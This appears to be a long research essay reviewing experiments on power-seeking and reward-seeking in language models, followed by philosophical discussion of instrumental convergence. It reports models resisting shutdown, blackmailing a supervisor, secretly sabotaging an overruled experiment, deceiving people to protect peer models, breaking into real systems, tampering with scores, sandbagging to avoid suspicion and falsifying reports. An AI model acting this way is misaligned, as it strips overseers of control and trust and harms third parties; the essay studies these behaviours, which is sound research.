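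An agent that changes its goals more than once can end up working against its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that wants paperclips forming an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks. To build trust, each rewrites itself to value both equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that wants more thumbtacks and no paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both agree because, by their new goals, the extra thumbtacks will more than make up for the lost paperclips. The first machine chose each change, and it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by including in the first change a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original goal, but a partner that saw the rule would have had less reason to trust it.

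## Experiments on power-seeking in language models

Suppose you ask an AI agent to set up secure logins on a server. It does the job, but also gives itself a key to get back in later, which nobody asked for and the job didn't need. If the agent also collected access, money or influence when its job was to sort email or book flights, we would have good evidence that it seeks power. The jobs need to differ because an agent that took keys only on servers might have copied the habit from a careless administrator.

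That would still not show whether the agent wanted power for its own sake. One way to find out, based on the devaluation test, is to remove whatever the power was useful for and see whether the agent still seeks power.

Few experiments come close to this standard. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming AI, observes that researchers often measure power-seeking by whether a model escapes human control or beats people by illegitimate means. A common stand-in is whether the model refuses to shut down. A model might do any of these things for reasons that have little to do with power.

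### Extra access on a server

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) counted a model as seeking power if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what its task required. They put seven models in charge of a simulated server, one at a time, and gave each a series of ten maintenance tasks. The models could finish every task without extra power, but extra power might have seemed useful. Each model went through the series ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

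An AI judge flagged 51 of these tasks for power-seeking, and human checkers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4 per cent of all the tasks. Corrected for the judge's mistakes, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither rate has much to do with a desire for power. Gemini could see the names of upcoming tasks, and after finishing one it sometimes started on the next, guessing what it was supposed to do. Grok 4 Fast gave up on hard tasks after four or five attempts, so it had less opportunity to misbehave.

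In half of the runs, Azarm and colleagues warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of their tests. The threat alone didn't increase power-seeking, which the judge flagged in 1 per cent of tasks with the threat and 2 per cent without it. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by going back to repair its earlier failures, and it openly gave its pass rate as the reason.

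The judge caught blatant power-seeking in all 40 runs where the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro outright to expand its privileges and persist despite termination signals. It could still have missed subtle cases, since people checked only a sample of the tasks it had passed. The tasks were also short. Models sought power in 8.7 per cent of tasks that took them 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer. Some of this difference may be due to Gemini's confusion, but it is still a reason not to assume that the rate would stay low in a job lasting weeks.

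Refusals to stop were far more common. The models sometimes received an alert, with the correct security code, telling them to abandon their work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs, and Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the alerts, mostly because they might be fake. Azarm and colleagues left these refusals out of their power-seeking scores. That seems right as a judgement about motive, although a model that mistakes a real alert for a fake one is just as hard to stop as one that seeks power.

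### Switching models off in mid-task

Palisade Research ran the best-known shutdown test, which Thorstad describes as the most comprehensive so far. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

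Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Thorstad reports that Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent once the prompt put this instruction above every other. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93 to 97 per cent. Palisade tried its instructions in different parts of the prompt, which may explain the disagreement.

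In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers rebuilt the test to find out why models resist. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro a thousand times in each of these versions:

| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown matters more than the task | 100% |
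| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No special instruction, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

These figures aren't comparable with Palisade's, because Google DeepMind counted anything but immediate compliance as a failure, even if Gemini only tried to save its answers first. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the warning to allow shutdown, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its work. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 or more of their runs.

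The last row of the table is close to a devaluation test. Once Gemini had handed in its answers, staying on was no longer any use for the task, and it let go every time. An agent that valued survival for its own sake should have resisted at least occasionally. (A thousand runs without a failure are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.)

A reader of the post objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, the clear instruction outweighed the model's reason to resist without removing it, and nobody can write an instruction against every kind of misbehaviour that might be useful to a model. One of the researchers replied that a model that resists because shutdown would ruin its current task is different from one that training has made generally self-protective. The first explanation is enough to account for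 the results. The reader saw no real difference, since a model that thought harder would find that survival helps with more and more tasks.

Both are partly right. The experiment supports Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents will go after what is useful to them, and counts against a strong wish to survive for its own sake. But a model that resists only for the sake of its task could still be dangerous if that task never ends, like the pi machine's.

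### Blackmail, sabotage and loyalty

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company, according to TechTalks' *Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study*. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown. The Jerusalem Post reports misconduct in as many as 96 per cent of scenarios, most often when the model faced replacement or its goals conflicted.

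Anthropic has since reported much less misbehaviour in the blackmail tests, so *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looks for other kinds. In one scenario, the model being tested is the main research agent on a project at an AI company. The team wants to train away a model's capacity to report on its own states. The agent has objected on that model's behalf, and the project lead has overruled it.

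Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, and in 11 of them it secretly altered the experiment while presenting it as normal. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once. The other ten models never did, but most sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission and then told the team.

This looks like a bid for influence that didn't serve the assigned task, which was to run the experiment. However, Lynch and colleagues found the scenario by searching for failures, largely with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so we can't infer from it how often such things happen in ordinary work. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out similar behaviour in the other models, since a model that misbehaved a tenth of the time would have a 12 per cent chance of not misbehaving in any of them.

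Models also protect one another. The OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro deceived people to prevent the shutdown of other AI systems. Fortune (2026) adds that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a system with which it had had positive interactions. This behavior is hard to explain if survival matters to a model only as a means to its own task.

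### How much depends on the wording

A few words can change the results enormously. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) used 76 written scenarios from He et al. (2025), a study of whether reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to pursue instrumental goals. Hoscilowicz added a short ending to each scenario, with one version instructing the model to put its objective first and keep control of the resources it needed, and the other instructing it to be open about its actions and accept being overruled.

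The 30-billion-parameter Instruct version of Alibaba's Qwen3 proposed or endorsed actions such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself in 82 per cent of its answers with the first, encouraging ending, and in 3 per cent with the second. For a version not yet trained to follow instructions, the rate fell much less, from 60 to 25 per cent. Versions trained for longer reasoning did not consistently have higher rates than Instruct versions. With the encouraging ending, the smaller reasoning model had a rate of 82 per cent, against 72 for its Instruct counterpart, while the larger one had a rate of 73, against 82.

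These were single written answers, and a model may recommend something it wouldn't carry out. Both endings also pushed the model in some direction, so the experiment shows how easily people can steer Qwen3 but not what it would do without a push.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) examines which features of a situation lead models to misbehave. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put 23 models into 11 simulated workplaces and varied 12 features independently over 628,653 runs. In one workplace, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees, and one of them recommends getting rid of the assistant.

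Järviniemi and colleagues had to avoid a selection bias that easily arises when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose researchers write a hundred scenarios in which someone threatens the model, and keep the one with the most misbehaviour. If they then remove the threat and misbehaviour declines, it might have declined anyway, because the original count was probably high partly by chance. Järviniemi and colleagues also had to rework their scenarios until the models misbehaved, but they tested each change on random combinations of features and models so that they wouldn't favour threats in advance.

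Giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with what people wanted, had some of the largest effects on misbehaviour. When either feature made a clear difference, it increased misbehaviour 92 per cent of the time. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. Whether the misbehaviour would work made hardly any difference, which is surprising if the models were using it as a means to an end, because they should then have had less reason to misbehave when it wouldn't work.

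The models may have overlooked the difference, since the scenarios often included paragraphs about goals and threats but only hints about whether an action would succeed. Some of the misbehaviour was also mild. In the scenario where conflict had the most effect on recent Claude models, they held back an urgent email their user had told them to send, and often asked for clarification instead, as a cautious assistant might.

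### Recklessness on real systems

Outside tests designed to study power-seeking, the most serious evidence comes from hacking exercises that went wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In each exercise, the model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

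Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed a phone number to register an email account, so it tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy the number. When that failed, it registered another way and published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed the software, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In Anthropic's later experiments, making it clearer that the systems were real didn't much change what Mythos 5 did until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

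Mythos 5 looked for money and access that nobody had offered it, but it sought the money to get a phone number, which it needed for the exercise. Its behavior therefore doesn't supply the evidence that the laboratory tests lacked, that models value power for its own sake. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model was pursuing anything except the task. None of the models tried to hide what it had done or to work with other agents, and some tried to abandon the exercise. A model that valued power for its own sake should have shown some interest in money or access that didn't help it find the secret.

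Omohundro's chess robot robs banks for a similar reason. The incidents therefore support his prediction that an agent with a narrow aim will take what it needs, even though most of the models' other tasks give them no reason to attack anyone. They also show, on a small scale, what Thorstad calls underweighting, because the models gave too little weight to the people they might harm. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time.

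A separate incident occurred in July 2026 during an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 10 such runs out of 122 across all seven models in the exercise. If both counts cover the same runs, the other six models did this only once in 79 runs, so not every capable model was this reckless.

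### Means, obedience and imitation

The idea that models seek power as a useful means best fits the shutdown tests and the hacking incidents. Gemini stopped resisting shutdown once it had finished its task, and Mythos 5 looked for money when it had something to buy. The idea fits less well with the models that protected other AI systems, and with the finding that models misbehave about as often when misbehaving won't work.

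Another explanation is that models are obeying a strongly worded goal. Telling a model to achieve its objective above all else is arguably asking it to resist interruption. Fortune reports that another team at Google DeepMind found that self-preserving behaviour almost disappeared when prompts left out such language, which businesses hardly ever use. Obedience to the prompt explains Hoscilowicz's results, and perhaps some of the blackmail. It can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged an experiment that its team had told it to run. It also doesn't fit the tests at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, because Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that their prompts didn't stress the importance of the assigned tasks.

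Models might also be imitating what people have written. *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* (Gulf News) reports that Anthropic now believes Claude's blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to survive. A model given a scenario in which an AI faces shutdown and an executive has a secret may continue it the way such stories usually go. In another article on the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, Fortune (2026) suggests that models may protect their peers because human writing is full of people who protect their friends, and even strangers. Imitation would explain why a vivid conflict affects models more than the chance of success does, since a threat suits the story whether or not it works.

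Imitation is a less convincing explanation for the hacking incidents. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 kept changing its plan when something failed, as an agent pursuing a goal would. Imitation would not be reassuring anyway, because blackmail would harm the executive just as much if the model had got the idea from a novel.

Different explanations are probably right for different experiments, but none of them requires a model to value power for its own sake. The closest thing to a final goal in these results is the models' concern for other AI systems, which looks more like loyalty than a desire for power.

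### Models that suspect a test

All these experiments are harder to interpret if the models can tell they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as it should. At that rate, only 40 in a thousand cases would be free of that suspicion. If the model had a 1.4 per cent chance of seeking power in each of those 40, the rate found on the simulated server, there would be a 57 per cent chance that it sought power in none of them.

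A model that suspects it is being tested may or may not act differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that when Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings, it found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about how the choices changed or whether they improved.

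A model that recognises a possible test might behave well for the examiners, or it might treat the situation as a puzzle and break rules it would otherwise follow. In 33 per cent of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply, it questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89 per cent for failures after a warning to allow the shutdown. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed little visible difference in behaviour when it mentioned a possible test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it did so, and in 4 of the other 8.

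A model that says it thought nothing was real may not have a good excuse for misbehaving. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the British incident and found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence because, as Carlsmith argued about training, a model can benefit from behaving well whatever it wants.

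## Experiments on reward-seeking in language models

Suppose a programmer asks a language model to repair a function that converts dates, and an automatic grader tests the function on ten dates and records a score. The model could write code that gives the right answers only for those ten dates. It could write working code in a style that it expects the grader to score higher, even though the programmer asked for a different one. Or it could edit the file that stores the score and enter 100 per cent.

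Writing code that handles only the ten test dates is *reward hacking*, or exploiting a badly specified task. Following the grader's taste rather than the programmer's is *grader-pleasing*. Editing the file is *score tampering*, the only one of the three that is wireheading in the strict sense, because the score then no longer depends on the code. Africa and Ting (2026) explain in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that the distinction matters in practice because better tests would catch a model that had memorised ten dates but would not stop one that could change its own score.

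None of these acts proves that a model wants reward. A model might skip difficult tests only because skipping them earned reward in training, as Turner's account of reward would suggest. And a model that does want reward may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards what the programmer wants.

### Cheating and what comes with it

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes an experiment that trained language models in four games, each with a loophole. One loophole let a model tamper with its reward, and another let it evaluate its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

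*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects several examples of models also cheating outside experiments designed to tempt them. METR, which evaluates AI models, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. Anthropic caught a Claude Mythos model obtaining a task's answers without permission. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It evidently had a grader in mind, but avoiding suspicion would help a model with almost any goal.

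Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves in other situations. Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research taught a model some ways of cheating, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train its real models. As they expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to fake agreement with its trainers' aims and to cooperate with malicious people. When they had it work on code for their own paper, it tried to sabotage the code. Safety training based on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

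A desire for reward doesn't explain the sabotage very well, since nobody was rewarding the model for it. Perhaps the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so training it to cheat also made it less trustworthy in those ways. If so, learning to reward hack can make a model dangerous without making it a reward-seeker.

### Models that set their own score

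Africa and Ting tested score tampering in its simplest form by letting models grade themselves. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Their training method makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did when its reward was above the recent average.

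In the control condition, the model answered and received a reward based on the quality of its answer. In the "honest" condition, it also graded itself between 0 and 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, its grade was the reward. The model saw the same self-grading instructions in the honest and selfgrade conditions, so any difference between them must come from whether the grade determined the reward.

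Africa and Ting first proved that an optimal agent in the selfgrade condition would give itself a perfect grade. Suppose honest work earns at most *r* < 1 in a round. A perfect grade earns 1, and the agent can give itself another in every later round whatever it does now. The perfect grade is therefore better by at least 1 − *r*, however much the agent discounts the future.

The trained models behaved similarly. On the summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting measured *grade inflation* by subtracting a model's average accuracy from its average grade. On the summaries, inflation reached about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't. On the film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero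 or negative when it wasn't.

The inflation of 0.55 in the honest condition may come from the scoring method rather than overconfidence. Africa and Ting scored each summary by how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary, so a good summary could score low if it used different words. A model that gave a decent summary 0.75 would look badly overconfident if the overlap was only 0.2. The extra 0.37 in the selfgrade condition is better evidence of tampering, because both conditions used the same scoring method.

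Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that they can add together. But in the selfgrade condition a right answer earned nothing, so Mistral more likely just kept an ability it already had.

The experimenters had also given the models a way to tamper with their reward, as Olds and Milner gave their rats a lever. A model could learn to give itself high grades without representing the grade as its reward, because training would reinforce any high grade it happened to give. The experiment shows that ordinary training will produce wireheading if a model can set its own grade, but it doesn't show that a model would search for a way to do so.

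*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) presents, as a toy project, an experiment in which a model's ratings of its own answers shaped its character. Zhong asked Alibaba's small model Qwen3.5-2B about topics such as moral dilemmas and its own feelings. After each answer, the model chose a reward for that answer from 0 to 9. Zhong rewarded the rating itself only for being a valid number, so the model had no direct incentive to give high ratings.

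Zhong ran this experiment sixty times with the same prompts in the same order, and the model turned out differently each time. Some versions claimed to have feelings or to love the universe, one was loyal to the Party, and another wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. One version raised its score without improving its answer, by declaring that the answer was complete and deserved full marks. If choosing its own rewards led a mind towards one particular set of values, we might expect some sign of it in sixty runs, though a model this small is weak evidence about more intelligent ones.

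### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety company Apollo Research, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They changed the model's beliefs about the grader, then watched whether its behaviour changed too. Their method resembles the devaluation test, in which experimenters change a rat's appetite for food.

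They started with matters of taste in the programming language Python. For example, a programmer can build a list with an explicit loop or with a shorter expression called a comprehension. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and transcripts of meetings. One copy learned that the grader rewarded comprehensions and that users preferred loops. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

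gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader likes them) − (share when users like them)

If the first copy used comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that favoured users over the grader would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero.

The researchers had to give two parties opposite preferences because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early attempt, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leaders and then taught it only that European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leaders would want to comply with the law, and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model that only wanted to help users might adopt the grader's style because it believed users liked that style too. Teaching the model that users like the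 opposite removes that reason.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might take it for a test. In one such case, GPT-5.5 wrote code the way the user wanted because it suspected it was being tested. The invented documents never described how AI models behaved, so the models couldn't imitate behavior they had read about.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leaders. The method nearly always identified the right party. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The training may not have been enough to reverse the original model's tendency to favour the grader.

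They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leaders and an invented European law. When two of those other parties conflicted, the models' preference between them changed much less, so the later versions had not merely become more obedient to anything they read. The trend was clear in short programming problems but weak or mixed in some other tasks.

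In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
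|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Switching the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

The table also shows why counting how often a model cheats is a poor way to detect reward-seeking. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it thought would score well. It broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that doing so would score well, but only 9 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke its promise 24 per cent of the time under that second belief, so the late version would seem more trustworthy to a developer who saw only those results.

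The method can also identify models that cheat. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards raised its average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points on the choice between loops and comprehensions. The same kind of training raised Kimi K2.5's gap only from 2 to 15 points. Evidently, some models can go through a lot of reinforcement learning without coming to favour the grader much.

Olmo 3 may be another of these. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with versions of this open model from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and didn't find the effect. The o3 result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking. The released o3 may also differ from the versions in the study, because OpenAI gave it safety training.

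Other companies' models show some sign of the tendency, though. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's internal workings differed between training tasks that were easy to cheat on and those that weren't, and that the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. So the representation was affecting the model's behaviour, even when its written reasoning never mentioned a grader.

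### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If some training runs produce reward-seeking and others don't, it would help to know why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced *Trait Selection Decomposition*. This is a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait, such as a tendency to cheat, more or less common. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy mathematical model, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

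A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each round of training multiplies the strength of any strategy that works in that round by 1.01. If all 1,000 rounds are about mazes, a maze-solving habit and a wish for reward both grow by the same factor, about 21,000, so whichever was stronger at the start stays stronger. If the rounds are instead divided equally among a hundred kinds of task, the maze habit works in only ten rounds and grows by about a tenth, while the wish for reward still grows 21,000-fold. Even if the wish for reward started ten thousand times weaker than the maze habit, it would end up nearly twice as strong.

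In the model behind *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it was at the start. Making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start increased the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

But many other things are useful in every kind of task. Arithmetic is one, and it isn't reward-seeking. A sincere wish to do what the user asks is another, as long as the grader rewards it. Varied tasks give reward-seeking an advantage over narrow habits, but the advantage over helpfulness comes from cases where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want.

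Even rare mistakes by the grader could matter if training is long enough. Suppose the grader is wrong in 5 per cent of rounds, so that only reward-seeking works in those rounds, while both strategies work in the rest. If each faulty round multiplies the ratio of reward-seeking to helpfulness by 1.01, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or only about 1.6, after 1,000 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the factor is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. Real training is much less tidy, but the calculation is a reason for developers to worry more about faulty graders as they train models for longer.

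One remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that it may exploit the grader's mistakes. A model that exploits them is then following instructions, so a model that wants to be helpful gets almost as much reward as one that wants reward. Redwood Research cites this technique as one reason reward-seeking is far from certain to arise.

### Small agents with a button

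Developers might also hope to make cheating pointless by limiting how much reward it can bring. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this idea on small neural networks that learned by trial and error to move around a grid. Unlike language models, these networks had no knowledge of what reward is.

In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Getting there earned nearly 1 if the agent was quick and 0.1 if it took until the last step. The agent also had three needs, which were to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and grew slowly. Metoyer added up their squares to get a total *drive*, D, and rewarded the agent at each step by however much the drive fell. Over an episode of T steps these rewards add up to

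(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

because everything in between cancels out. The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't fall below zero, so no agent can earn more than 0.75 from its needs, whatever it does. An agent can let a need build up and relieve it again, but the reward for relief only makes up for what it lost while the need was growing.

Some agents also had a button that set all three needs to zero. An agent with perfect foresight would press it once or twice and still go to the goal, since it could collect both rewards. Metoyer found that such plans always earned at least 1.46 in discounted reward on 200 sample layouts, about twice the most an agent could get without reaching the goal.

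The agents didn't learn to do this. Only 2 of 80 agents with the button learned to solve the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, none of the 20 agents with the button succeeded, while all 20 without it did. The agents with the button kept their needs low and earned about 0.7, so they were nearly as satisfied as they could be but left most of the available reward uncollected.

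The agents failed to learn other behaviour more than they became obsessed with the button, despite their resemblance to the rat that ignored its food. Metoyer reports that their choices stayed close to random throughout training. When their needs grew slowly, they pressed the button in only 6 to 10 per cent of steps, less often than the 14 per cent expected from chance.

This may be because the needs normally led agents to the goal by rewarding them for taking the key and opening the door. With the needs already at zero, those steps earned almost nothing. But that can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no needs did better than agents with needs and a button to satisfy them. Under the main training settings, 11 of 20 agents with no needs solved the task, compared with 1 of 20 with needs and the button.

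With a penalty of 0.01 for each press of the button, 3 of 20 agents solved the task, and with a penalty of 0.1 all 20 did. So a cap on reward doesn't by itself keep an agent working on its task, but a small penalty for taking the shortcut may. The experiment also gives a reason not to predict what trained systems will do from what would be optimal for them, since the best plan included solving the task and almost none of the agents found it without the penalty.

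### Reward as a means or an end

Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants a grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect something else, such as its current goals. But their method can't tell the two apart, because either model would write comprehensions if it believed the grader liked them.

The late version of o3 followed the grader's supposed wishes in tests where no grader was rewarding it. In some of the transcripts, it reasoned that its work was probably being graded, or that it might be in training. It may have followed those wishes because it expected a reward, so the tests don't show that it valued approval for its own sake.

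A closer equivalent of the devaluation test would be to convince a model that its score had no consequences, because nobody would look at it, train the model on it or use it to decide whether to release the model. A model that wanted high scores only to keep its goals or gain influence should then lose interest in the score. If it kept pleasing the grader even when that interfered with its other goals, reward would look more like a final goal, though researchers would still have to rule out habit.

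It would be hard to convince the model in the first place. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes researchers' attempt to find out whether a model wanted reward as a means or an end. Almost any mention of reward led the model to speculate at length about the exercise's real purpose, including what the testers wanted it to think they wanted. The researchers could have found support for nearly any interpretation in this speculation.

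How dangerous a reward-seeker would be depends partly on how far into the future it seeks reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that many such AIs would need little to satisfy them, and that one that cared only about the reward for its current actions would share no goal with its other copies. It considers reward-seekers more likely to arise than AIs that scheme for long-term ends, and easier to defend against at first, but warns that vastly superhuman ones would pose an enormous risk of loss of control.

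That warning rests more on arguments like Cohen's about the camera than on these experiments. The late o3 broke a promise about an editing tool so that it could finish a single task, and the self-grading models inflated a number that the experimenters had told them to supply. Neither had to plan for future rewards or protect its score from people who might take it away, so the results can't show whether a model that seeks a high score on its current task would also seek power to secure future scores.

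## Whether the convergence depends on truths about values

The arguments that agents would seek power or wirehead are predictions, but they contain words such as "useful", "better" and "rational", which could carry a hidden judgement about what is worth having. We can check by writing out the premises and asking whether each could be true in a world where nothing was good or bad.

The argument for power needs roughly these five:

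1. The agent has a final goal.
2. It chooses the available action with the highest expected utility, by its own utility function.
3. For most goals, more power would raise the chance of success.
4. The agent knows this.
5. It can get power without giving up more, by its own ranking, than the power would gain it.

The argument for wireheading needs four:

1. The agent's utility depends on how high its reward signal is.
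2. A physical process produces the signal, and the agent can change that process.
3. The agent can find out how.
4. Changing the process would bring it a higher total signal than doing what the signal was meant to encourage.

Someone who thought that nothing was good could accept all nine premises. The claim that power helps with most goals is about cause and effect, and applies to good and bad goals alike. Words such as "gain" and "giving up" refer only to the agent's own ranking, so every premise would still hold if we replaced the digits of pi with screams of pain. "Reward" doesn't imply that the agent has earned anything, and could be replaced with "the number in the register".

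Bostrom worded his claims so that they wouldn't depend on truths about values. He wrote about intelligence, meaning skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, rather than rationality, because some philosophers expect more than that skill from a rational agent. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he prefers agony next Tuesday to a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning. He might schedule all his dental surgery for Tuesdays, and he would still need money to pay for it.

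An author of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* has also said that the convergence thesis doesn't assume moral realism. An agent that thought murder was wrong might have a reason to avoid becoming a murderer, but defenders of the thesis can't use that reason to show that agents in general would protect their goals.

### Whether taking the means is a norm

The premise most open to challenge is that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. If a woman wants to keep a tooth, knows that only a dentist can save it, and stays at home for no reason, she seems to be doing something she ought not to do. Many philosophers therefore regard "take the means to your ends" as a requirement of reason. If the convergence thesis relied on that requirement, it would rely on at least one truth about how agents ought to behave. And as *Against All Reason?* (Finlay 2023) explains,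 philosophers in Kant's tradition argue that anyone who accepts one command of pure reason has no principled reason to rule out others, including moral ones.

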